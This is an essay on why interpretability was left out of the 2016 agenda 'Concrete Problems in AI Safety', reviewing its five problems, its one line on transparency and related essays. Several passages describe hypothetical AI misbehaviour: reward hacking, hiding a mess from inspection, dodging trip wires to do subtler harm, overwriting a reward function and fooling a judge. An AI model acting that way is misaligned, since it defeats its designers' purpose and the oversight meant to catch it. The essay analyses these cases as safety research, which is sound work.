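# Why interpretability was not among the five problems of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

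## What was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and why does the missing topic need explaining?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), is a 29-page research agenda on accidents in machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. It describes five open problems, reviews existing work on each, and suggests experiments that other researchers could start on. Jacob Steinhardt, one of its six authors, posted the first version online on 21 June 2016, and a revision followed on 25 July.

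Dario Amodei and Chris Olah are joint first authors. They and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group. John Schulman was at OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory less than a year old. Paul Christiano was at Berkeley, and Steinhardt was at Stanford. In OpenAI's announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and Greg Brockman credited the Google Brain researchers with leading the work. By August, Amodei had moved to OpenAI. He called Olah his main co-author in an interview with Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, which Conn (2016) published as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*.

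In 2016, machine learning researchers did not agree that AI safety was worth their time. Conn had watched that summer's White House symposia on AI, where speaker after speaker insisted on discussing only short-term issues, and she recalled Andrew Ng of Baidu comparing worry about long-term AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Amodei told Baum that he had read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writers on machines smarter than humans, and found them thought-provoking, but as a researcher he wanted to focus on the kinds of systems people were already building. The technical literature on how such systems go wrong was scattered across largely unconnected papers, and much of it predated the recent advances in neural networks. He wanted one document that would gather the old work and outline what to do next.

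He was pleased with the reception. Oren Etzioni, a vocal critic of long-term worries about AI, told a reporter that these were the right people asking the right questions. People who worried about the long term liked the paper too. In a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) recommended it on behalf of the funder Open Philanthropy as a guide to the research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. He added that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisors of the organisation.

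### The basic terms

Every machine learning system needs a measure of success, called its objective function. Amodei explained to Baum that for a speech recogniser, this might be the share of words the system gets wrong. For an image classifier, it might be the share of pictures put in the right class, and for a program that plays Go, the chance of winning. Training adjusts the system little by little to improve the measure. In the systems that most interested the authors, training adjusts a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers arranged in layers. The trained network is called a model. Anything the designer leaves out of the objective function has no direct influence on what those numbers become.

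In supervised learning, a system trains on examples paired with correct answers, such as recordings with transcripts or photographs with labels. A model trained on recordings with transcripts then transcribes new recordings.

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error, without being given the correct answers. The agent, which may be a robot or a program playing a video game, takes actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that reflects how well things went. Over many attempts, it comes to favour the actions that led to more reward. The formula that determines the reward is called the agent's objective function. Amodei had become especially interested in RL in the year before the interview because engineers use it where software controls physical things, such as robots, self-driving cars and the power supply of Google's data centres. He thought that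 more can go wrong once a system acts on the world directly, and that much of it is quite mundane.

Amodei and colleagues used "accident" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, to mean harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that arises because people designed the system badly. A criminal who uses a well-built system to harm someone has not caused an accident in this sense.

### The five problems

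One example, a robot that cleans offices, runs through the whole agenda.

- Avoiding side effects. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across the room, it has no reason to steer round a vase that stands in the way. The harm falls on a part of the environment that the objective function does not mention.
- Avoiding reward hacking. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can score perfectly by closing its eyes, and one that earns reward for each mess it cleans up can make new ones. The score is high and the designer's purpose is defeated.
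- Scalable oversight. What the owner really wants might be a room that would still satisfy them after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody can inspect every training attempt for hours. The robot has to learn from a few expensive judgements together with cheap substitutes, such as whether any dirt is visible.
- Safe exploration. A robot that is still learning has to try actions whose results it cannot foresee. Trying out mopping strategies is fine, and putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet is not.
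- Robustness to distributional shift. A robot that learned on factory floors that harsh chemicals work well may do damage with them in an office. The authors wanted systems that perform well on unfamiliar data, or at least detect that they are performing badly.

The last of these had a notorious real example. Google's photo software had labelled black people as gorillas the year before, and Amodei told Baum that one cause was training data showing mostly white people. The software should have detected that the picture was unlike anything in its training data and not labelled it.

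Little of this was new. Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five problems. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, where he described all five as minor issues at the time that would matter for future systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* added the selection of problems and a scheme that sorted them by where the fault arises in building a system.

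### The topic that is missing

Interpretability is the study of what a trained model computes internally and why it gives the outputs it gives. It is needed because training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in the network, so no programmer can say what they do. A researcher could watch which objects the cleaning robot throws away, while an interpretability researcher would examine its network to find what it has learned to treat as rubbish.

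The 2016 paper calls interpretability "transparency" and gives it one line near the end: "How can we understand what complicated ML systems are doing?" The line is in a list of related concerns that also includes privacy, fairness, security, abuse and policy.

The omission is odd mainly because of Olah. He was already known for visualizing neural networks and had helped make DeepDream, the Google project that produced hallucinatory pictures from a network's own internal responses. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the blogger evhub (2019) introduced him as a contributor to many of the most exciting interpretability results of the previous five years, and in the next sentence as a co-author of "Concrete Problems". Evhub did not remark on the omission, but readers may wonder why Olah's own subject was not one of the paper's five problems.

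The omission also needs explaining because interpretability later became one of the main branches of AI safety research. The siblings Daniela and Dario Amodei founded the AI company Anthropic with Olah and others in 2021. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, they described the company's bet on "steerable, interpretable and reliable" systems. In a later essay on interpretability, Dario Amodei wrote that working out how models operate seems to be of overriding importance, and he named Olah as one of the first to attempt it systematically.

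The omission may not be much of a puzzle, since any list of five problems leaves out nearly everything. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, welcomed the list as comprehensive "though likely non-exhaustive" the day after the paper appeared. Fairness and privacy, which also grew into large fields, got a single line each, as interpretability did. Interpretability's later prominence is weak grounds for faulting the list, because nobody could know in June 2016 which lines of research would flourish.

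What survives these objections is smaller and, I think most readers would agree, still worth asking about.

When "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was published, Chris Olah, one of its two lead authors, was already researching interpretability. That research bore on how AI systems behave, but the paper left it out of its agenda on how they can go wrong. Olah's blog post makes the omission a little stranger, because he wrote it under his own name, went through the five problems for a general audience, and did not mention interpretability.

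There are five possible explanations, and more than one may be true. First, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" may have been meant to list ways in which a system comes to do harm, and the opacity of a network may not have counted as one. Second, the omission may reflect the paper's interest in reinforcement learning, since it was largely concerned with robots and other acting agents, while most interpretability work at the time dealt with image classifiers. Third, interpretability methods may have been too immature. They produced striking pictures, but there were no independently known right answers to check them against. Fourth, the paper favored problems on which people could run experiments right away, and interpretability may not have offered suitable ones. Fifth, Olah and others were already working on interpretability elsewhere, so including it may have added little.

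### What there is to go on

None of the six authors appears to have explained the omission in public. This is normal, since people record why they put something into a paper far more often than why they left something out. There may have been no decision to record if nobody proposed a sixth problem, or somebody may have proposed one and failed to persuade the others. An early draft or an email could settle the matter, but none has come to light, so any answer has to be an inference.

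The best evidence is the paper itself, which shows what the authors counted as a problem and what they required of one. The next best is their statements from that summer, which are close to the event but short. They were meant to present the five problems, so a topic's absence from them proves little. The longest is the interview with Baum. Conn's introduction to it named transparency as one of the issues that kept coming up at the White House symposia, but neither man returned to it. Baum asked about each of the five problems in turn, but not about what the authors had left out.

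Earlier writings help show where the list came from. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledges informal essays by Steinhardt and Christiano as inspiration for parts of the paper. It also cites Olah's own visualization work beside its line on transparency, so Amodei and colleagues had not forgotten the topic.

The later testimony is more detailed but less reliable. It begins in July 2017, when Amodei appeared as the paper's co-lead author in 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017). *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017), published the same month, gives notes of a talk in which Amodei named transparency among the areas where he wanted to see more work. He could have changed his mind in the year since the agenda. Olah's testimony starts later still. 80,000 Hours billed its episode with him as his first long interview, and he was already at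 Anthropic by then.

The closest thing to an account of how the problems were chosen comes from *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among Anthropic's co-founders. Amodei recalled that he and Olah had decided to write down some open problems in AI safety and ground them in the machine learning of the day. A second speaker, apparently Olah from context, called the paper "almost a kind of political project". He said that many people did not take safety seriously, so the goal was to collect problems that people agreed were reasonable, often ones already in the literature, and to find credible authors at several institutions. He had talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publication. Looking back, he thought the paper's choice of problems had held up poorly, though it had worked well as an exercise in building consensus.

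He was recalling this years later, when he had reason to see the list as dated. By his account, a topic in 2016 had to be one that sceptical colleagues would accept as a reasonable safety problem. He did not say whether anyone ever judged interpretability by that test.

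## What does the paper say about understanding how a system works inside?

The word "interpretability" does not occur in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". A text search finds only two related words, "interpreted", about an agent's actions being read as a code, and "interpret", about an agent that has to understand speech. Neither is about understanding a model. The paper uses "transparency" three times in 29 pages, once under side effects, once under scalable oversight, and once in a list of neighbouring topics near the end. Only the use in that list refers to understanding a trained model from the inside.

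*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a later research agenda, uses "transparency" in a technical sense, to mean inspecting the inner workings of a system. In the everyday sense, a colleague is transparent if she is open about what she is doing, without anyone having to examine her brain. Amodei and colleagues had something like the everyday sense in mind when they wrote about side effects and oversight.

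### Transparent behaviour

The passage on side effects describes a "reward autoencoder", an idea for which the authors thanked Greg Wayne. An ordinary autoencoder has two parts that engineers train together. One part turns an input into a code and the other tries to rebuild the input from the code alone, so training favours codes that keep the important information. In the version for agents, the input is the agent's reward function and the code is the agent's actions. An outside observer who sees only those actions has to work out the agent's goal. Training would favour agents whose goals are easy to work out, a property that Amodei and colleagues called "goal transparency".

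They wanted an agent's goal to be easy to infer from its behaviour because this might discourage damage. If a robot carries a box across the room and steers round the vase, an observer can easily tell what it was meant to do. If it smashes the vase on the way, the observer has to wonder whether breaking vases was part of the job. Such damage makes the goal harder to infer, so an agent trained to make its goal clear should tend to avoid it, without anyone having to write a separate penalty for every vase, socket and wall.

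The observer in this scheme never looks at the agent's network. The agent scores perfectly if its actions reveal its goal, however the network computes them. Reading a goal from the network itself is a separate problem, which was still open nine years later. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states in its interpretability section that nobody can inspect an AI system's goals directly and that a system's behaviour only sometimes follows coherent principles. It recommends research on how systems represent goals internally. Incoherent behaviour is also a problem for the reward autoencoder, because an observer can decode a goal from actions only if the actions consistently serve one.

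Under scalable oversight, the paper mentions transparency in a discussion of semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent in this set-up sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts (a random 10% in the simplest experiment suggested), but all of them count towards its final score. It does better if it can find easily observed signs that predict the reward, such as the user's face on seeing the room. Hiding a mess under the rug makes that sign unreliable, because the user looks pleased while the true reward is low. Amodei and colleagues therefore thought that a rare but reliable reward "may incentivize communication and transparency by the agent".

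Much depends on the reward being reliable. If the few thorough inspections also miss what is under the rug, a robot that hides the mess earns as much as one that cleans it up. An interpretability researcher might ask whether the robot's network still represents the mess after the robot has covered it up. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not raise that question. It seeks honest conduct from the robot through well-designed rewards.

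### Remedies that leave the network closed

The paper could have included interpretability as a tool for the five problems, without giving it its own heading. At least three passages seem to be natural places to mention it.

One is about trip wires, which are plausible weaknesses that designers leave in a system on purpose. An agent with correct values should not exploit them, so Amodei and colleagues suggested monitoring them and stopping the agent immediately if it does. This method detects a bad aim only when the agent acts on it. They wrote that trip wires do not solve reward hacking, and that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap, avoid it, and go on to do less obvious harm. Good behaviour around the trap would then be no evidence of good aims, and the inside of the network would be a natural place to look next. Their paragraph ends with the risk that the agent avoids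 the trap, and they then turned to how hard the whole problem seemed.

Learned reward functions are another weakness, and perhaps the easiest to exploit. "The office is clean" is too abstract to write as a formula, so a designer may have to train a neural network to recognise clean offices and reward the robot according to the network's output. Amodei and colleagues warned that people can fool such networks with adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to cause mistakes. They also warned that a learned reward may be far too high for some inputs. Since the robot's training amounts to a search for high reward, the robot may find those inputs.

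*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does not suggest the natural step of checking in advance what a reward network has learned to treat as a clean office. Olah had already taken part in a similar check on an image classifier. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) generated pictures of what the network classified as a dumbbell and found arms attached. *Concrete Problems* proposes adversarial training, in which the network is trained on examples made to fool it. It also proposes capping the total reward and combining several reward functions, for instance by taking the lowest of their scores. Finally, it imagines turning the reward function into an agent of its own, which would search for situations that the system rates highly and a human rates low.

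That search comes close to interpretability. Feature visualization, which generates an input that strongly activates a chosen part of a network, would involve a similar search if applied to the reward network's output. But the purpose is different, because Amodei and colleagues wanted a reward that is harder to fool, and they could have had one without anyone finding out what the network had learned in training.

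Distributional shift was a third opportunity to discuss how a system works inside, because the authors were worried about failures that go unnoticed. A robot may rely on a trained vision system to judge whether its route is clear, and that check can fail silently when the surroundings differ enough from the training data.

The methods that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reviews for dealing with unfamiliar data are statistical. Suppose the training inputs come from a distribution p₀ and the inputs in actual use come from another, p*. If the relation between inputs and correct answers is the same in both, an engineer can weight each training example x by p*(x)/p₀(x), so that examples typical of the new setting count for more. The weighted errors then give an estimate of how the model will do there. This estimate is very noisy unless the two distributions are close. Nobody can test the assumption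 that the relation stays the same, and the paper notes that this could lead to silent failures. It also discusses unsupervised risk estimation, which tries to estimate a model's error rate on new data without correct answers, by making assumptions about how the errors are distributed. As an experiment, it suggests training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset so that its confidence remains accurate on noisy or accented speech.

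All of these methods treat the model as a device that turns inputs into outputs and is sometimes wrong. None of them involves finding out which features of the input the model relies on, or whether those features will mean the same thing in the new setting. Where the paper discusses human involvement, people examine individual cases rather than the model. In one example, a classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that the patient's data isn't flagged for a doctor to inspect.

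A few proposals do deal more with the system's internals. Amodei and colleagues suggested that agents that plan by predicting future states could be rewarded based on those predictions. An agent would then lose reward for planning to overwrite its reward function, before it had done so. They also described "adversarial blinding", a way of training a model so that it carries no information about a chosen variable, such as how its reward is generated. They recommended formal verification of parts of a system as a form of careful engineering, which means proving mathematically that those parts behave as specified. They also mentioned model repair in their discussion of distributional shift, in which engineers alter a trained model until certain safety properties hold.

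These proposals are the closest the five problem sections come to interpretability, but they avoid its central difficulty of working out what the numbers in a trained network do. Engineers can reward or punish a plan because they built that kind of agent to make explicit predictions. Blinding removes information without anyone having to learn how the network stored it. Verification and repair both require someone to state the desired property in advance, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concedes near the end that formal verification is often infeasible for modern machine learning systems.

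### The line among the related problems

A section called "Related Efforts" follows the five problems. It covers engineers who verify aircraft and traffic systems, researchers concerned with superintelligent AI, and earlier calls for safety work. It ends with the six "related problems in safety", including transparency, each with a single question and some references.

The question under transparency asks how people can understand what complicated machine learning systems "are doing". Taken alone, that could refer to the study of behaviour. The references make the meaning clear, since all four are attempts to look inside neural networks:

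- Olah's essay *Visualizing Representations* (2015), on picturing how a network arranges its data internally.
- Jason Yosinski and colleagues' *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), which introduced software for visualizing the features in each layer of a network.
- *Inceptionism*, by Mordvintsev and colleagues, the source of the dumbbell pictures.
- *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, by Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), on generating realistic pictures that strongly activate single neurons.

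Olah wrote one of these alone and another with two colleagues, and Yosinski co-wrote the other two. The four date from January 2015 to May 2016, a month before the agenda, so the authors were citing very recent work by two small groups of researchers.

Nothing in the entry suggests that the authors valued transparency less than the other topics listed with it. Transparency and policy have four references each, fairness and security have six each, privacy has two and abuse has one. The sorting was also fairly rough. An earlier paper by Nguyen, Yosinski and Jeff Clune, on meaningless pictures that networks classify with high confidence, is listed under security, although it comes from the same line of research as the works under transparency.

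Amodei and colleagues introduced the list by saying that many of its topics are closely related to accidents or overlap with them. At the end of the list, they said that research on these topics has "both urgency and great promise" and that they expected fruitful connections with the five problems. But this praise was for all six topics together, and they did not explain how transparency might connect to any of the five problems. The examples of the reward network and the trip wire suggest that they could easily have done so.

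In the introduction, the authors declared strong support for work on "privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy", but left out transparency. That sentence leaves out abuse too, but the paragraph before it mentions military uses of AI and cites the same open letter on autonomous weapons that the paper later cites under abuse. Transparency is therefore the only one of the six topics with no counterpart in the introduction. We can't conclude much from this, because the authors were listing effects on society that already worried people, and the workings of a network are not such an effect. They may also have written the two lists at different times and never compared them.

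The announcements that accompanied the paper are even weaker evidence. Neither OpenAI nor Olah mentioned any of the six related problems. Olah was summarising the agenda, which did not include transparency, so his silence about his own field is less strange than it seems.

One of the lead authors had written or co-written half of the work cited on interpretability, so ignorance of the topic cannot explain its omission. Low regard is also an unlikely explanation, because the authors called the topic urgent and promising. They classed it as a field close to accident research and left others to work out its ties to the five problems.

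## Was interpretability already being pursued without the paper?

Interpretability research was under way before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in June 2016, and it continued afterwards without being promoted in the paper. Olah had written a long essay on it after an internship at Google, and DeepDream had made a version of it famous. Perhaps the authors saw no need to promote a subject that already had researchers and readers.

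This division-of-labour explanation requires both that interpretability research already existed and that the authors treated existing research as a reason to leave a topic out. They did not do so elsewhere in the paper. The explanation is still appealing, partly because it fits how warmly they described the related problems.

### Why Olah wanted to look inside networks

Olah published *Visualizing Representations* in January 2015, 17 months before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". He wrote that his real goal was to understand the internal operations of deep neural networks, and the reasons he gave concerned human understanding.

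One reason was practical. When he looked inside a network that translated English into French, he was surprised to find that its internal summary of a sentence depended mostly on the first word. He suspected that researchers were missing many such surprises because making pictures of a network's internals was inconvenient.

Olah's larger reason for studying trained networks was to learn about the data. He compared a network to a telescope, since people can learn about a telescope by looking through it, but what they learn about the stars is more remarkable. A network trained on Wikipedia could yield a map of its articles, and similar tools might help people understand data that human senses cannot handle. Olah expected computers to start understanding things that people do not, and he thought good interfaces could decide whether AI became "a black box or a cognitive tool that extends the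 human mind".

Olah wanted to open two kinds of black box, deep learning itself and the tools people build with it. He did not mention accidents in connection with either. He came closest to discussing a harmful system in a passage on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model learns to use in place of words. He reported that the most "masculine" words in one set tended to concern the military and leadership, and the most "feminine" ones reproduction, romance, healthcare and entertainment. A fairness researcher might have asked what would happen if somebody built a hiring tool on these numbers, but Olah treated these associations as a reflection of the culture that produced the text and hoped sociologists would find the technique useful.

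The DeepDream blog post, five months later, came closer to addressing safety. Mordvintsev and colleagues, including Olah, asked how to check that a network had learned the right features. They suggested that pictures could help correct "training mishaps", which are similar to accidents in the 2016 paper's sense. But they devoted much of the post to the strange images and ended by wondering whether networks might become a tool for artists.

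Olah's published case for interpretability therefore relied little on AI safety. He did not need an agenda on accidents to justify the work, which is some evidence for the division-of-labour explanation.

Amodei's description of him in August 2016 is consistent with this. In the interview that Conn published, Amodei said that his main co-author had "done a lot of work on visualization and blogs for teaching machine learning", and did not describe this as safety research. But this was a passing introduction for a general audience, and Amodei identified the other co-authors only by where they worked.

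Later in the interview, Amodei was asked about researchers who leave the social impact of machine learning to somebody else. He called research "a process of specialization" and said that not everyone can work on everything. That sounds like the division-of-labour explanation, but he was not discussing what the paper had left out.

### What Steinhardt and Christiano had written about opacity

The paper also grew out of an existing debate about AI safety. Amodei and Steinhardt had been part of that debate since at least October 2013, when they met Yudkowsky and others to discuss the strategy of his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a discussion recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). By 2015, Steinhardt and Christiano were both publishing the informal essays on safety that the 2016 paper acknowledges as inspiration. Both men had written about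 opacity, which makes its absence from the five problems harder to explain.

Steinhardt, then a doctoral student, posted *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, an essay for other researchers, on 24 June 2015, six days after the DeepDream post. He argued that people should put at least as much thought into building an AI as into building a bridge, and listed four faults in machine learning models.

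The first fault Steinhardt listed was opacity. It is hard to understand how a model with hundreds of thousands of parameters (the numbers set in training) reaches a prediction. Practitioners usually responded by studying individual errors to see which features of the input had mattered most. Steinhardt did not think this would work in the long term, because it took substantial effort even for systems with narrow tasks. The second fault was that models are monolithic, with no separate parts an engineer can change safely. The third was fragility, and he gave the example of a program for recognising names in text whose accuracy fell from 92% to 58% on a superficially similar dataset. The fourth was that nobody could say with much confidence when a model would work in a new situation.

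The last two faults are recognisably the 2016 problem of distributional shift. Steinhardt had deliberately kept opacity separate from the fourth fault. He explained that knowing when a model will work means predicting its future behaviour, whereas opacity is about "understanding the internal workings of the current system". A year later, he and his co-authors made prediction under new conditions one of their five problems and gave internal workings a single line.

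Steinhardt also listed opacity among the ways advanced AI might cause a global catastrophe. The others were cyber-attacks, autonomous weapons, mass unemployment, and a powerful AI pursuing too narrow a goal. He blamed opaque trading systems for problems such as the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour. He feared that, in the long term, people might lose the ability to understand or intervene in systems that help run governments and economies.

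Only the narrow goal became part of the five problems, as side effects and reward hacking. The other four dangers fall under related problems listed at the end of the 2016 paper: cyber-attacks and weapons under abuse, unemployment under policy, and opacity under transparency. The topics seem to have been sorted by a general rule, which makes it less likely that interpretability was left out because of a low opinion of it in particular. Opacity does differ from the other three, however. Cyber-attacks and weapons mostly involve people who mean harm, and unemployment can follow from systems that work perfectly, whereas the Flash Crash, the example of opacity, was unintended.

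Steinhardt ended with five research directions where he thought important progress was already possible. The five problems cover most of them.

| Steinhardt's research direction in 2015 | Where the topic appears in the 2016 paper |
|---|---|
| Learning human values instead of writing them in by hand | Methods for learning rewards, in several of the five problems |
| Learning from weak or indirect evidence | Scalable oversight |
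| Formal specification and verification | Remedies for reward hacking and distributional shift |
| Transparency | One line among the related problems |
| Strategic assessment and planning | Partly under policy, among the related problems |

In his short case for transparency, he argued that it should be fairly easy to make sure an AI's effects are good if people can follow how it reaches its decisions, and fairly hard if they cannot. He expected transparency to be difficult to achieve, especially for systems that decide through long, complicated calculations, so he wanted better techniques. So one of the six authors had made a direct safety argument for interpretability a year before "Concrete Problems" appeared.

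Verification is a useful comparison because it was one of Steinhardt's themes, and difficulty alone did not keep it out of the main sections. In August 2015, Steinhardt discussed it with Open Philanthropy (2015) as a way to prove that an algorithm meets certain requirements, or "contracts". "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) covers contracts in a passage of its section on distributional shift, though it describes verification as often infeasible for modern systems.

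Christiano had also worked on transparency. Steinhardt credited him with arguing for the value of transparent AI systems and with proposing "advisor games", a framework that might make the idea precise. In the spring of 2016, on his blog "AI Control", Christiano described the "informed oversight problem", which is that a person who judges an agent's work may need to know how the agent produced it. For instance, an agent rewarded for writing original stories might copy one that the judge has never read, and the judge could not detect this from the story alone.

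Christiano's interest in what an overseer can know did partly reach "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Amodei and colleagues based much of their discussion of semi-supervised reinforcement learning on one of his essays. In that discussion, they hoped reliable rewards would make an agent open with its user, but they did not propose studying its network.

Taylor et al. (2016) gave the theme more attention that summer, making informed oversight one of eight research areas in a MIRI research agenda. They wrote that many of the eight were "already seeing interest from the larger ML community", so they evidently did not consider such interest a reason to leave an area out.

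### How well established was the subject?

Machine learning researchers had begun to organise workshops on interpretability by 2016, and the field's two main conferences each hosted one that year. The International Conference on Machine Learning hosted a workshop on human interpretability in New York on 23 June, two days after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" went online. NIPS hosted one on interpretable machine learning in December.

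The New York conference also hosted a workshop on "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", and Amodei and colleagues cited a paper from it on repairing trained models. So researchers were already holding separate meetings on reliability and interpretability. Someone collecting the literature on how systems fail could easily have taken most of it from the reliability researchers and treated interpretability as a related field.

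Still, conferences often use workshops to make room for young subjects, and the people closest to this one thought it had barely begun. In *Visualizing Representations*, Olah described the two black boxes as problems "we're only beginning to attack". *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* said that understanding of how large networks operate had "lagged behind" the ability to build them. Steinhardt thought that very little research addressed any of the four faults he identified, compared with the effort to make systems more capable, and that machine learning researchers would readily agree the faults were real.

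If everyone already accepted that opacity was a problem, as that last remark suggests, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had less need to argue for it. But the paper was meant to present topics that sceptical colleagues would find reasonable, and a problem that nobody disputed should have been a strong candidate.

The 2016 paper comes closest to stating the division-of-labour explanation just before its list of related problems. Amodei and colleagues wrote that, apart from research directly on accidents, there was "substantial work on other topics". This describes all six topics on the list together, and they cited only four works for transparency. The sentence separates the topics by whether they concern accidents, and nothing in it suggests that Amodei and colleagues set a topic aside because enough people were studying it.

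Interpretability research did not suffer from being left out of the agenda. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) recalled that DeepDream had grown into a small art movement while the research behind it continued, with new results in the online journal Distill in 2017. This does not show whether the *Concrete Problems* authors were counting on that in June 2016.

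### Did existing work keep other topics out?

Existing research on a problem did not necessarily keep it out of the paper. Amodei and colleagues gave safe exploration a full section, although they called it arguably the most studied of their five problems and referred readers to two thorough reviews of the literature. Amodei told Baum, in the interview published by Conn, that their contribution was mostly to summarise earlier research and suggest how it could connect with advances in robotics.

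A problem could be included in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" even if it already had a large literature. The paper explains in its overview of the five problems that where a sizable literature existed, as it did for safe exploration and distributional shift, much of the section would review it. Where little existed, as for side effects and reward hacking, the section would try to define the problem more clearly and suggest broad approaches.

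A topic could also be one of the five problems when one of the paper's authors was already working on it. The section on distributional shift cites Amodei's research on speech recognition and a paper by Steinhardt and Percy Liang on estimating a model's errors without knowing the correct answers. The section on scalable oversight uses Christiano's essay. Olah's research on neural networks, however, appears only among the related problems.

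Safe exploration suited Amodei's aim of updating older safety research, since researchers had not yet tested some of its methods with deep networks. But the interpretability research that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cited was already about modern networks, and the latest paper was less than a month old, so there was little to update. Olah was also doing some of that research himself.

This is probably the most defensible version of the explanation. It gives a reason not to review the literature on interpretability, but in its five main sections "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also explains how each topic relates to accidents and proposes experiments. Most of that work had not yet been done for interpretability. Olah had written mainly about human understanding, and Steinhardt had made the safety case in a short paragraph. Both men co-wrote "Concrete Problems", and a section on interpretability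 could have combined the two.

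## Did the paper's idea of a safety problem exclude interpretability?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts safety problems "according to where in the process things went wrong", meaning the process of building a machine learning system. Interpretability may also not have fit this scheme, because a network that nobody understands may be working well.

### Three places where things go wrong

In the interview Conn published in August 2016, Amodei explained the scheme before going through the five problems. He said he had always found it useful to start from its three categories.

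In the first category, the designer writes an objective function that rewards something other than what they intended. Better training doesn't fix this, because the system does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Side effects and reward hacking are both in this category.

In the second category, the designer knows the right objective, or can find it out by asking somebody, but cannot practically check it often, so the system has to extrapolate from a few answers. Amodei's example was a cleaning robot that finds a concert ticket. If the concert was yesterday, the ticket is rubbish, and if it is tomorrow, the owner will want it. People would not want a robot that asked about every object it picked up. Scalable oversight is the only problem in this category.

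The third category covers systems that have the right objective but have not learned enough. Amodei and colleagues wrote that such a system would behave correctly if it had "perfect beliefs", but its training data is too thin or badly chosen, or the model is too simple to capture what matters. Amodei compared it to a child who has never touched a stove, and who may be learning about the world in the right way but still burn somebody. Safe exploration and distributional shift are in this category.

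Opacity has no obvious home in any of the three. None of the authors gave this as a reason for leaving interpretability out, but an argument on their behalf is easy to construct:

1. The five problems are causes of accidents.
2. Opacity does not cause accidents. It makes them harder to foresee and harder to find.
3. Interpretability is therefore a means of dealing with accidents, and has no place on a list of their causes.

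"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does discuss safety problems in terms of their causes. It considers the objection that a bad objective function is just one designer's mistake, and so not a subject for research. It replies that wrong objectives emerge from "general causes", such as a robot seeing only part of the office, and that addressing those causes could be a real contribution. The difficulty of reading a network does not cause its objective function to be wrong.

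### Are the five problems really causes?

All five headings name something to achieve or avoid, so they don't show whether the paper's idea of a safety problem excluded interpretability. "Scalable oversight" is the clearest case of a problem named after its remedy, the fault being that the true objective takes too many resources to check often. One could also restate interpretability as a fault, that nobody can tell what a network has learned, which is likewise a limit on what people can find out.

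However, a shortage of oversight changes the robot's behaviour and opacity does not, which favours the argument. When people can check only a few of its decisions, the robot gets less guidance and may learn the wrong thing, but a given network will throw away the same concert ticket whether or not anyone can read its numbers.

But Amodei and colleagues also wrote that a thorough inspection might recognise reward hacking that a less thorough check would miss, and they hoped that progress on oversight would help with other safety problems. To that extent oversight is also a means to an end, and the paper still gave it a section.

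Distributional shift fits the argument less well, because one of the goals "Concrete Problems" set for it was detection, meaning a model that "knows when it is performing badly". Amodei told Baum that the aim was to "both detect and remedy" unfamiliar situations.

A defender of the argument can answer that the system itself does this detection and can then hold back or ask for help. Such detection is part of how the system behaves, whereas interpretability informs an engineer. But this answer is incomplete, because "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also calls for statistical assurances about how often failures would happen. Those assurances would mainly help the people deciding whether to deploy a system, rather than the system itself.

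So the first premise is true of the three categories but only loosely true of the work inside them. The categories also may not have determined which problems were included. Amodei told Baum that "we actually split the five problems into three general categories", which suggests that the problems came first. The recollection in *Building Anthropic*, of collecting problems that people already agreed were reasonable, also suggests this. If the authors devised the categories to organize an existing list, the categories cannot explain why a topic was missing from that list. At most, they may have kept anyone from noticing the gap.

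### Does opacity cause accidents?

The second premise depends on how broadly one defines a cause. Someone investigating a fall on an unlit staircase would probably mention the lack of light, even though it did not directly make the person fall. Amodei and colleagues described an accident as a case in which a system that people "designed and deployed" for a task produced "harmful and unexpected results". If people had known what the network had learned, they might have made a different decision about deploying it, or they might have expected the results.

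Steinhardt, who had blamed opaque trading systems for the Flash Crash, might well have rejected the second premise in its strict form.

The premise is partly true. Nearly every large neural network is opaque, including those that never harm anyone. The paper's introduction attributes accidents to wrong objectives, carelessness about the learning process, and "other machine learning-related implementation errors". An engineer who trains an opaque network has not made an error, because no equally capable transparent network was available. A classification of errors would therefore tend to leave opacity out.

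### Goals that nobody specified

The scheme leaves out opacity, but its larger gap is that no category clearly covers a system that has learned to pursue a goal other than the one its objective function specifies. This can happen because training selects for a good score, and systems with different goals may get the same score. The three categories place the problem in the objective function itself, in how often people can consult it, or in what the system knows about the world.

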